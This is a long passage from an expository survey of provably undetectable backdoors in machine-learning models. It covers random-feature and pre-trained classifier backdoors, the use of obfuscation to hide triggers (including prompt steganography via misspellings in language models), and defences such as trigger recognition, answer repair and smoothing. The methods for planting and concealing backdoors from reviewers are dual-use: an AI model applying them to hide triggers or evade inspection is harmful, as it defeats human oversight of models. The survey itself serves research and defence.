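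Unlike Snoogle, the key-holder here can't choose the network's answer and can only change an input without changing the answer much. Adding z alters each pixel by one brightness level, which nobody would notice. The holder can instead add a large multiple of z. In the clothing example, an ankle boot covered in visible noise was still closer to the original, by the network's measure, than another picture of a boot was. This could help someone get a heavily altered picture past a system that looks for copies. An honest trainer could also prove who made the model by revealing z, which nobody else could have found.

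Bogdanov and colleagues found that the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength of less than one. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

The network's formula suggests how an outsider could change an answer without the key. If the outsider changes a single input number by 1, each feature's clock hand moves by one of that feature's random weights, which is typically most of a turn or more and differs from feature to feature. The hands scatter around the dial, so the cosines take unrelated values and the sign of their sum is nearly random. If the answer doesn't change, the outsider can try another input number. Two attempts should be enough on average, and each is a much smaller change than adding the key. In the Python implementation, a random fake key changed 49%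 of the answers, which is consistent with this. The researchers took this as a sign that the backdoor responded only to the real key, which flipped far more. But someone who can run the model and try ten fake keys would fail to change an answer only about once in a thousand times, if the attempts are independent.

The undetectability theorem still holds, and it implies that the outsider's method must work about equally well on honest networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. So a bank that used random Fourier features would have a fragile classifier even with an honest trainer. The 2022 definition required that the key-holder could change any answer and that nobody could detect the tampering, but it did not require that changing answers be hard for everyone else.

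The key still has some value because it is a single offset that works on nearly every input, and its holder doesn't need to run the model to check. Honest networks almost never have an offset that turns every feature by half a turn, so finding one would expose the tampering, and an outsider can't do that efficiently. Snoogle could therefore still sell its service to applicants who have no access to the bank's model. But it could have sold nearly the same service without planting anything, by keeping a copy of the honest model and testing small changes to each application.

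For a reviewer, the argument requires proving that a backdoor is undetectable and showing that an honest artifact would have been safer. The signature backdoor meets the second requirement when the original classifier is robust, and Bogdanov and colleagues' construction meets it for pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

All of these proofs assume that the weights are drawn from a known random distribution, which isn't true of ready-made models. Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the ReLU construction to such models.

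*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* modifies only the last few layers of a trained image classifier. In each of these layers, the attacker adds a weak signal along a secret sparse direction to some of the weights and hides it with Gaussian noise. A faint pattern added to a picture activates the first secret direction, and each modified layer passes the activation to the next until it reaches the attacker's chosen class.

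The paper proves that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell this model from the same classifier with only the noise added. As in the 2022 ReLU construction, an algorithm's advantage in telling the two apart tends to zero as the layers get wider but need not be negligible. The paper also proves that the noise alone barely changes the classifier's answers if most of its decisions are not too close. The researchers argue that any sound detector must therefore accept the noisy version, and so can't reject the backdoored one.

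Eggen and colleagues object that nobody would naturally produce the noisy version. A reviewer who can download the original classifier can subtract its weights from those of the noisy version and see that somebody has changed them. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the change was harmless, but could reject the model anyway, as with the program that wipes the disk when G(x) = s. The proof is more useful to an attacker if the original is unavailable or if people have an ordinary reason to add noise to their models.

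The other evidence comes from experiments on three types of network and three sets of pictures. The researchers ran three known detectors, which all try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, and found an average advantage of 0.12. Simply measuring accuracy would have worked better in some cases. On a standard set of small photographs, ResNet-18 networks averaged 86.8% accuracy with noise alone and 78.3% with the backdoor, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 points. A reviewer who rejected everything below 85% would therefore catch most of the backdoored models and reject hardly any of the others. Because accuracy is an efficient test, these particular models were not undetectable in practice. The theorem applies as the layers become very wide, and these layers were evidently too narrow for the strength of the signal. With a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, the backdoor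 lowered accuracy on the same photographs by only 0.2 points and still worked 99.6% of the time.

Further training for twenty passes over 1% of the original training data cut one backdoor's success rate from 61% to 22% but left two others above 99%.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by reshaping weights the model has already learned. They fit a boundary between the network's internal representations of two classes, such as two kinds of object, and take the direction that crosses it. They keep only the largest entries of this direction and increase the variance of one layer's weights along it. Adding an optimised pattern to a picture then pushes the picture from one class to the other. They point out that every network that can separate two classes must have such directions, so the attacker only has to amplify one that already exists.

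Eggen and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet and a vision transformer, where it had high success rates with little loss of accuracy. They tried five known defences, including pruning rarely used weights, adding noise to the weights and two methods of reconstructing the trigger, and none removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. But they did not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. They showed that detecting it amounts to distinguishing two unknown distributions of weights, and conjectured that this is intractable in practice when the reviewer has no clean model for comparison. The 2022 proof doesn't apply to this attack because it requires a secret direction chosen at random, and here anyone with enough pictures of the two classes could fit a similar boundary and look along the same direction.

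## What does program obfuscation add?

A signature check can put a backdoor in any classifier, but anyone who opens the model will see the check. The white-box constructions pass a full inspection, but they need a network with a large block of random weights. A trainer might get both advantages by adding the signature check to any model and then scrambling the whole model with an obfuscator. An obfuscator is an algorithm that takes a program and returns another that behaves the same way and isn't enormously longer or slower, but whose code should be unintelligible.

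Diffie and Hellman suggested such a "one-way compiler" in 1976, in the paper that introduced public-key cryptography. Programmers have since tried many ways of jumbling code, with poor results. In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) report that attackers broke all 97 obfuscated programs submitted to a 2021 contest before it ended.

### A program that recognises its own code

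Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", so that reading its code would reveal nothing beyond what anyone could learn by running it. More exactly, for every efficient algorithm that reads the obfuscated code and answers yes or no, there should be another efficient algorithm that can only run the program and that answers yes with almost the same probability.

With such a tool, a hostile trainer could obfuscate the signature backdoor. A reviewer who read the weights would then be no more able to detect it than one who only ran tests, and tests can't distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

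In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) give the full version of their 2001 proof that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof relies on the fact that someone who has a program's code can give it to another program as input, while someone who can only run the program can't.

Consider a program with two modes and two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long. In lookup mode, it outputs β if the input is α and k zeros otherwise. In test mode, it takes the code of another program as input, runs that code on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

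Anyone with an obfuscated copy can switch it to test mode and give it its own code, set to lookup mode, as input. It outputs 1, because obfuscation must preserve behaviour and the copy therefore still turns α into β. A dud with the same test mode, but whose lookup mode always returns zeros, almost certainly outputs 0 when given its own code.

Someone who can only send queries can't tell the real program from the dud. They would have to guess α to see a difference in lookup mode. To get a 1 from test mode, they would have to submit a program that outputs β on input α, which means guessing β. The code therefore reveals a fact that queries don't, however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled it.

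The full proof needs some changes. Test mode has to stop after a fixed number of steps in case the other program runs forever. Circuits, which are programs built from a fixed set of logic gates, are harder to handle because each accepts inputs of only one length, and an obfuscated circuit may be too long to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues solve this with a more elaborate test mode built from a one-way function. They also construct programs whose entire source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, although queries alone reveal essentially nothing about that code.

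Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can turn every program into a virtual black box, so the hostile trainer needs a weaker guarantee. They describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived", and their theorem doesn't rule out hiding a loan classifier with a signature check.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation hides

The same 2001 paper proposed a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It requires the obfuscated versions of any two programs to be computationally indistinguishable if the programs are the same size and give the same output on every input.

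For example, one program might calculate (x + y)² − (x − y)² and another 4xy. They always give the same answer, and adding some idle steps to the shorter one makes them equal in size. After iO, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two the programmer started with, even if it has both originals for comparison. (Jain and colleagues use a version with sixteenth powers, where the equivalence is harder to see.)

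iO does not hide what the program computes. Anyone can try a few numbers and guess that the answer is 4xy. It also can't protect a secret that every equivalent program gives away, so an iO version of the two-mode program would still reveal that it wasn't the dud. And the definition guarantees nothing about two programs that differ on even one input. If a third program calculated 4xy but returned zero for one secret pair of numbers, the definition alone would not imply that its obfuscated version looked like the others.

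Converting a program to a standard form, such as a fully expanded polynomial, would perfectly hide how someone wrote it, because equivalent programs would become identical. But the expanded form can be exponentially long. Jain and colleagues describe iO as a "pseudocanonical" form, in which equivalent programs only have to look the same to efficient algorithms. They also point out that if efficient algorithms could solve every problem in NP, they could compute true standard forms, so iO would exist. But one-way functions would not exist in that case, and neither would the backdoors in the earlier sections. A hostile trainer therefore needs both iO and some other source of secrecy.

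Despite these gaps, iO is in one sense the best possible obfuscation, a result that *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits to Goldwasser and Rothblum. Suppose P′ is a version of a program P that hides P's workings especially well. Padding P to the length of P′ and applying iO gives a program indistinguishable from iO applied to P′. Anyone holding P′ could apply iO to it themselves, so the obfuscated P reveals nothing useful that P′ didn't already reveal.

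### Twenty years of broken candidates

Nobody had a mathematical candidate for iO until 2013. Most of the early ones used multilinear maps, a new and poorly understood tool, and for several years cryptographers alternated between attacking the candidates and repairing them. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based only on problems that others had already studied for different purposes. It needed four assumptions. Their 2022 account needs three, each in a somewhat stronger form than usual:

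- Learning parity with noise: if someone writes down many linear equations in secret numbers, modulo a large prime, and adds random errors to a small fraction of the answers, the answers look random to every efficient algorithm.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator: some generator stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) bits, for a constant τ > 0, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
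- The decision linear assumption: in certain groups related to elliptic curves, someone who sees g, gˣ, gʸ, gˣʳ and gʸˢ can't efficiently tell gʳ⁺ˢ from a random element.

A large quantum computer would break this construction, because it relies on the groups in the last assumption. A reviewer who kept a copy of an obfuscated model might then find out, years later, what it contained.

The amount of computation required is a more immediate problem. Sahai told *Communications of the ACM* that the scheme's overhead was too high to be worth estimating. The same article mentions a 2016 implementation for a function that outputs zero on every 80-bit input except one. It used techniques that cryptographers now consider insecure. This function is about the simplest program that could have a trigger, yet running the obfuscated version took three minutes and more than 10 gigabytes of memory.

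Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the conservative constructions would run for longer than the lifetime of the universe. He calls the running time of a newer design, Diamond iO, "planetary" rather than galactic, but still infeasible. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replaced one very slow step with matrix multiplications, which they estimate makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The remaining steps now take almost all of the running time, and the researchers still describe iO as far from practical.

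The speed also depends on newer assumptions about lattices. Researchers have already found attacks on some forms of one of them, evasive LWE, though Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, describes ways to avoid the known attacks.

Few people have measured how much time and storage any of this takes. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, the Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO team found that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of 16 answers could replace it. The table would also hide the original code perfectly, because equivalent programs have identical tables. The team's figures may understate what a complete, secure version would need. According to Suegami's slides from July 2025, the implementation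 at that time encrypted only a key rather than the whole circuit, left out a hashing step and used settings that might be less secure than intended.

Lookup tables become impractical for longer inputs, because a 64-bit input would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. In its roadmap, *Machina iO*, PSE scheduled a working obfuscator for 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, a small greyscale picture of 784 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, is a 6,272-bit input.

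Other researchers are trying to avoid these drawbacks. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes "local mixing", which adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. No proof reduces its security to a known hard problem. Its designers hope people will come to trust it as they did hash functions, after it survives many attacks, and Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet".

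Witness encryption has progressed faster. It is a narrower tool that locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a particular puzzle can open it. iO would provide this by obfuscating a program that prints the message when given a solution. Torpey (2026), in *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous*, reports on a November 2026 preprint that presents a version practical enough for an ordinary laptop. However, witness encryption hides only a message, so it would not conceal a change to a classifier.

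### Hiding a clause that does nothing

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, shows what a hostile trainer could do if iO were practical. It builds on the disk-wiping program from the first section, which compared the pseudorandom output G(x) with a stored string s. A sensible reviewer would have rejected that program whether the clause was live or dead. iO removes this objection because a program with a dead clause behaves the same as one with no clause, so the two look alike after obfuscation.

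The honest vendor in this setting trains a network by any method, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The conversion rounds each input number to a fixed number of bits. If a small change to the input changes the network's output by at most L times as much, keeping k bits shifts the output by at most L/2ᵏ.

The hostile vendor does the same, but alters the circuit C before obfuscating it. The altered circuit divides the input into its main part w and two blocks of low-order bits, u and σ, and calculates

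C̃(w, u, σ) = the attacker's choice if G(u) = s and σ is a valid signature on w, and C(w, u, σ) otherwise.

The vendor makes s by running G on a secret seed. To activate the backdoor, the vendor writes the seed into u and a signature into σ.

The proof of undetectability has two steps. The first considers what would happen if the vendor replaced s with a truly random string. No efficient reviewer could notice the change, for the same reason as with the disk-wiping program, and obfuscating the circuit afterwards wouldn't make it easier to notice. The second step compares this altered circuit with C. When s is random, the clause is almost certainly dead, so the two circuits behave identically, and iO guarantees that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. So no efficient reviewer can tell a live backdoor from an honest model, even by inspecting every weight.

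A signature check alone would not be enough for this proof. Valid signatures exist for every application, even if only Snoogle can produce them, so Snoogle's model differs from the honest one on a vast number of inputs. The definition of iO does not cover two programs that differ in this way. The comparison with s allows the backdoor to be switched off without the reviewer noticing, and the signature prevents customers from reusing one another's triggers.

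The honest circuit must also be as large as the altered one, because iO's guarantee applies only to programs of equal size. An honest vendor would therefore have to pad its circuit with idle gates to make it as large as one with a backdoor.

This construction covers far more models than the 2022 white-box backdoors. The trigger can be a small change if the input has room for it. The vendor needs 640 bits for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. These would fit in the lowest bit of each pixel in a 784-pixel picture, changing no pixel by more than one brightness level. A loan application with five numbers would need to hold 128 bits in each, so the applicant's income, for example, would need about 38 extra decimal digits.

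The same tools can hide much more widespread faults. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that Moitra, Mossel and Sandon constructed in 2021. It fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, but is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well. A buyer with fresh, correctly labelled examples would notice the errors. Christiano and colleagues also use obfuscation in their proof that general circuits can't be defended at run time.

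### Language models and misspelled prompts

Text has no low-order digits in which to put a seed, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. They assume that two functions exist. The first takes a prompt and a secret string of bits and returns an altered prompt, and the second recovers the bits from the altered prompt. The hostile vendor builds a circuit containing both an honest language model and a malicious one. The circuit runs the recovery function on every prompt, applies G to the result and compares the output with s. The malicious model answers if the two match, and the honest model answers otherwise.

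The vendor then obfuscates everything, and the proof works as before, but it now requires much more padding. If the two models are equally large and share no parts, an honest vendor would have to pad its model to about twice its size.

The theorem also requires only that the hidden bits be recoverable, not that the altered prompt look normal or keep its meaning, which is an important part of the attack. A function that deleted the prompt and wrote out the seed in plain text would satisfy the definition. Kalavasis and colleagues sketch a more discreet method, in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled. Someone reading the prompts might well find this suspicious, even if nobody could find anything wrong with the model.

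The language-model version has no signature check either, because it is less clear how to divide a prompt into a part that is signed and a part that holds the signature. Anyone who intercepts a triggered prompt and knows the hiding method can recover the seed and put it into any other prompt.

### Why the honest models must be unreadable too

Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that iO alone does not give white-box undetectability. Obfuscating a backdoored model may hide the backdoor, but the model will no longer look like one straight from training. A reviewer who expected an ordinary network would see a huge circuit of logic gates and reject it.

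Kalavasis and colleagues deal with this by assuming that honest vendors also obfuscate their models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this makes the honest models contrived, since even they must contain neural-network versions of obfuscated circuits. The assumption makes some business sense. Kalavasis and colleagues note that obfuscation could protect a company's trade secrets and training data while letting customers run the model on their own computers. Microsoft already distributes Office as machine code without the source code. But obfuscation would disadvantage customers who wanted to adapt part of the model for another task, and iO currently requires too much computation for any vendor to obfuscate a useful network. The theorem's clean distribution is therefore hypothetical, and an iO-obfuscated model found today would be suspicious simply because it was obfuscated.

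A different construction might not need iO, a question that Kalavasis and colleagues leave open. But if a backdoor is undetectable, efficient reviewers must also be unable to reliably clear honest models. Suppose an efficient reviewer could confirm that 90% of honest models had no backdoor, and wrongly cleared only 1% of the backdoored ones. The reviewer would then distinguish the two groups with an advantage of 0.89, so the backdoor would not be undetectable.

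The Fourier-feature networks meet this condition without obfuscation. Their honestly generated weights are random numbers, and nobody can efficiently confirm that a given set of random numbers has no hidden bands. Even a short, familiar formula is therefore unreadable in this sense if it contains numbers whose origin the reviewer can't check.

Ordinary trained networks are also hard to read, but that alone doesn't mean the theorem lets a hostile trainer hide a backdoored network among them. The proof shows that two obfuscated circuits look alike, not that an obfuscated circuit looks like a network produced by gradient descent. To guarantee that the backdoored network looks ordinary, the trainer would need a different proof about the weights that ordinary training produces, and nobody can yet describe the distribution of those weights well enough to give one.

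A buyer can also give honest vendors a reason to explain their models. If a bank accepts only models that come with an explanation it can check, an obfuscated model stands out whether or not it has a backdoor. Requiring explanations may mean the bank gets a less accurate model, while someone reviewing plans may lose less by refusing unreadable ones.

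## Can a backdoor be stopped without being found?

A bank that has already installed Snoogle's classifier can take two precautions besides inspecting its weights, and neither requires knowing whether the classifier contains a backdoor. The bank can examine each application as it arrives and try to recognise any that carry a trigger. It can also use the classifier to calculate safer answers instead of trusting its direct ones.

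### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study the recognition of triggers through the game outlined in the first section. It uses a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
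3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender, who can read the function in full and run it on other random inputs, accepts or rejects the pair.

The defender should accept f and reject f*. Guessing succeeds half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

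The trigger x* must be random because otherwise nothing would distinguish the original function f from the backdoored one. The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x*. Suppose each possible function answers 1 on a single string of n bits and 0 on all the others, and every string is equally likely. An attacker who saw x* first could choose the function that answers 1 on x* as the original and one that answers 1 on some other random string as the backdoored version, in effect removing a backdoor rather than planting one. The defender would always receive a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

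If the attacker commits to f first, f will almost certainly return 0 on x*. The only function in the class that differs from f at x* is the one that returns 1 there, so the defender can win nearly every time by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

### Rare triggers are easier to recognise

For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

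max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above some threshold. It can approve or refuse any single applicant by moving the threshold. But no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. If the bank could set both a minimum and a maximum income, it would be 2. For neural networks, ARC notes, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

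The proof also shows that the best defender's confidence lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never falls below ½, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the attacker can hold every defender to a win rate of about 50%. For a network with d around a billion, the theorem guarantees 99% confidence only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 1.5 trillion.

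Reviewers who test random inputs are unlikely to find a rare trigger, but in this game the rarity helps the defender. If f* agrees with f almost everywhere, its answers on other inputs are good evidence of what f would have answered on x*.

The defender collects this evidence by running the suspect function on a batch of random inputs and giving the results to a learning algorithm, which predicts the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input. The defender needs no correctly labelled data, because the suspect function supplies the labels.

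A larger batch gives better predictions but is more likely to include answers that the backdoor has changed. Christiano and colleagues use batches of about 1/(5ε) inputs, so each has at most a one-in-five chance of containing a changed answer. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, a batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the learning algorithm is wrong on at most 0.5% of random inputs. With enough votes, the defender fails at most 1.5% of the time.

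No method can do much better against every attacker. The attacker can pick d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and choose the original labels by tossing coins. The other labels then contain no information about the label of x*, so a change to it can't be detected.

Christiano and colleagues describe the vote as replacing a "strange" function with a similar but more "normal" one. They also analyse a way to do this without relearning the function. The defender picks a random function from the class, favouring those closest to the suspect one, and checks whether the two agree on the input. The guarantee is slightly weaker, by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one such function instead of many to vote.

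### When the defender has limited time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time, so a real defender would need a faster one. A class is "PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable" if an efficient algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is right on almost all inputs. Using such an algorithm in the vote gives an efficient defence if ε is small enough, so every PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable.

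Some classes are defendable even though nobody can learn them. Christiano and colleagues give an example made of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't find a valid f*, so the defender can accept everything. To make the example less trivial, they let each function have one exceptional input, where it returns a stored answer. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but a defender who reads the function can see whether a given input is the exception. The proof relies on a shared source of perfectly random functions, though they conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also work.

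By contrast, no efficient method can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a program that uses a secret key to assign each input a random-looking bit. "Puncturing" the key at x* produces a new key that still gives the right bit on every other input, but the bit on x* looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

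The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and a special case that returns the wrong bit on x*.

Suppose a third program has the punctured key and a special case that returns the right bit. It behaves exactly like f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in one stored bit, and nobody with just the punctured key can efficiently tell the right bit from the wrong one. An efficient defender therefore can't tell f from f*, even if it knows the trigger, and can do only negligibly better than guessing.

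A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win the same game, because f* differs from f on only one input in 2ⁿ and the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially.

The attack works only if honest functions are obfuscated too, as in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues. The rules allow this because the attacker chooses the original function. A buyer who accepts only more readable models restricts the attacker to a smaller class F, which may be defendable.

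### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Decision trees are one such class. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the bits of an input, and each path ends at a leaf that contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defence counts how many different bits the tree tests for a given input, and rejects the input if there are too many.

The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so a leaf behind k such tests receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. If the tree has s leaves, those that each receive at most a fraction δ/s of the inputs together receive at most a fraction δ, so a random input rarely reaches one of them.

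Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after k tests in the original tree and after k* tests in the backdoored tree. Every input that reaches both leaves gets conflicting answers from the two trees. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the total, and the rules let the trees disagree on at most a fraction ε. The trigger was picked at random, independently of the original tree, so k is probably small. To satisfy the rules, k* must then be large, which the defender will notice.

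For a tree with 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, the defender should reject any input that needs 17 or more tests. This works against backdoors that change fewer than one answer in 10 billion. It takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs, so it is far faster than any defence based on learning.

A plan with contingencies can have a similar structure. If an action depends on an unusually long list of conditions, an executor could refer it back to a reviewer. But the proof relies on the input bits being independent. Real-world circumstances tend to occur together, so a long list of conditions might describe a common situation.

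Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way a function computes its answer. A natural next attempt, for formulas built from "and" and "or" gates, would be to check whether the input causes an unusual combination of values at any gate. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four bits, the original and backdoored formulas are

f = x₃x₄ and f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₂x₄)x₂ ∨ x₃x₄)x₃,

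where writing two bits side by side means "and", and ∨ means "or". They disagree only on the input 1110. In the general version, with n bits, the trigger is n − 1 ones followed by a zero. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any gate.

Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, which exposes the backdoor. In the general version, the extra term is true on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. A mechanistic defence might therefore need to rewrite a formula before checking it. If its assumptions hold, the puncturing argument implies that no efficient method of this kind can work for all circuits. Whether one can work for all shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, is an open question.

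### Repairing an answer with random queries

In the game, the trigger is drawn at random, but a real Snoogle chooses which applications to alter. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead lets the attacker choose both the model and the input, but not the true answers. The defender, who has only black-box access to the model, tries to replace its answer on that input with a safer one.

The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, a user can pick a random number, say 80, and ask the program for 37 + 80 and 45 − 80. It should return 17 and 65. The user then asks it to add those two numbers, which should give 82, the same as 37 + 45. All three calculations are correct in at least 55% of attempts. Repeating this with other random numbers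 and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

Anyone who can solve a "random self-reducible" problem on most random inputs can also solve it on any particular input.

This version wouldn't stop a saboteur who could choose where to put the errors. A program that gave wrong answers only for sums beginning with 37 would be wrong on just 1% of all sums, but the first query would always be one of them. A defense against a hostile model must make each query look like an ordinary random input, whatever input the attacker chose.

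Goldwasser and colleagues stop a backdoor without finding it when the true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers. To repair the answer on an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer at x*. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates. Each point, considered on its own, is equally likely to be any possible input, so a model that is right on most inputs will probably be right on both points, even if its answer on x* is malicious.

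Picking the points evenly along the line would put too many of them near x*. In a 20-dimensional ball, for example, fewer than one random point in a million lies within half a radius of the centre, but half the points spaced evenly along a line from the centre to the surface do.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about n of them. However, the two points are usually far from x*, so small errors grow when the defender extends the line to x*. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a model with 100 input variables, the theorem can guarantee a repaired answer within $1,000 only if the model is accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs.

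An attacker can still control where the repaired answer falls within that margin. If the true answers contain only harmless random noise, a second method prevents any systematic bias. It estimates the attacker's bias by comparing the model with some correctly labelled examples, then subtracts it. Errors also grow as about n^0.9 instead of about n.

For polynomials of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points on the line instead of two. This defense tolerates arbitrarily wrong answers on up to about 1/(20k) of the model's inputs, but small errors on the other inputs can grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ, where n is the number of input variables. For n = 100 and k = 2, this factor is about 160,000, ignoring constants.

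Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defender wants to recover the true polynomial from queries alone. For example, two polynomials can be almost equal nearly everywhere in a high-dimensional ball but differ by 1 at its centre. A model that fits one fits the other almost as well, so the defender can't tell which value at the centre is right.

### Replacing the whole model

For some functions of n bits, the defender can build an entire clean model. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, any function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. Goldwasser and colleagues call a function "τ-heavy" if all its non-zero weights are at least τ in absolute value. τ-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

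If the true answers are close to a heavy function and the suspect model is accurate, the model must give large weights to the same parities as that function. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm lists these parities by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. Since every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list, the attacker has essentially no influence over the result.

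For trees of depth about log n, this takes polynomial time, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone. But the theorem applies only if the suspect model is extremely accurate. With 100 input bits, the model can give at most one wrong answer in 360,000. Even for the simplest functions in the class, it must be right more than 99% of the time, so the tax authority's model, which is right 90% of the time, would not qualify.

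The result is guaranteed to be "canonical", meaning almost the same as a model drawn from a clean distribution that doesn't depend on the suspect model. It can still make mistakes, but an attacker can't choose which inputs it gets wrong.

The defender can check that the suspect model is accurate by testing it on random labelled examples. The assumption about the true answers is harder to check, and if it is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, nobody has shown that the true fraud labels for tax filings are close to a linear function of the filing, or to a sum of a few parities.

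Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the true answers were independent coin tosses, the answers on other inputs would not help the defender work out the answer at x*. The defender would also learn about as much from ordinary labelled examples as from the same number of queries to the model, so repairing the model would take at least as much work as training a new one.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

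Randomised smoothing relies on a different kind of regularity. The defender adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Researchers developed this method to defend against adversarial examples, and ARC notes that a version of it appears as a defence in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

Taking a vote over noisy copies of an input works only against triggers that are small compared with the noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian. If the trigger moves an input by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the distributions of noisy copies with and without the trigger overlap by about 96%, so the trigger can change an answer's share of the vote by at most 4 percentage points. If it moves the input by twice the standard deviation, the overlap is only 32%, and the share can change by up to 68 points.

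The defender therefore needs to know roughly how large a trigger might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The example key for the Fourier-feature backdoor had length 20. To keep its effect below 4 points, the noise added to each number would need a standard deviation of about 200, which would obscure inputs of size 1.

Noise would disrupt the signature backdoor if it reached the part of the input that held the signature, because changing a single bit normally makes a signature invalid. But a vendor who expected smoothing could design a backdoor that survives it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input close to a chosen target. The tax authority's vendor, for example, could make the model approve every filing that resembled a favoured taxpayer's. Such filings would be too rare to affect the measured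 accuracy, and smoothing would not remove the backdoor because the average of the nearby answers would also be corrupt.

Smoothing uses only points near the input, where a targeted attacker would concentrate the damage. The straight-line method avoids this problem by querying ordinary random inputs, most of which are far away, but it works only if the true answers follow a pattern that links distant inputs.

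### When repair is possible but recognition is not

A defender who can repair answers can sometimes use the repaired answers to recognise bad inputs as well. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study when this works in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. They assume that the trainer is honest and the attacker only supplies inputs, so their theorems don't cover planted backdoors.

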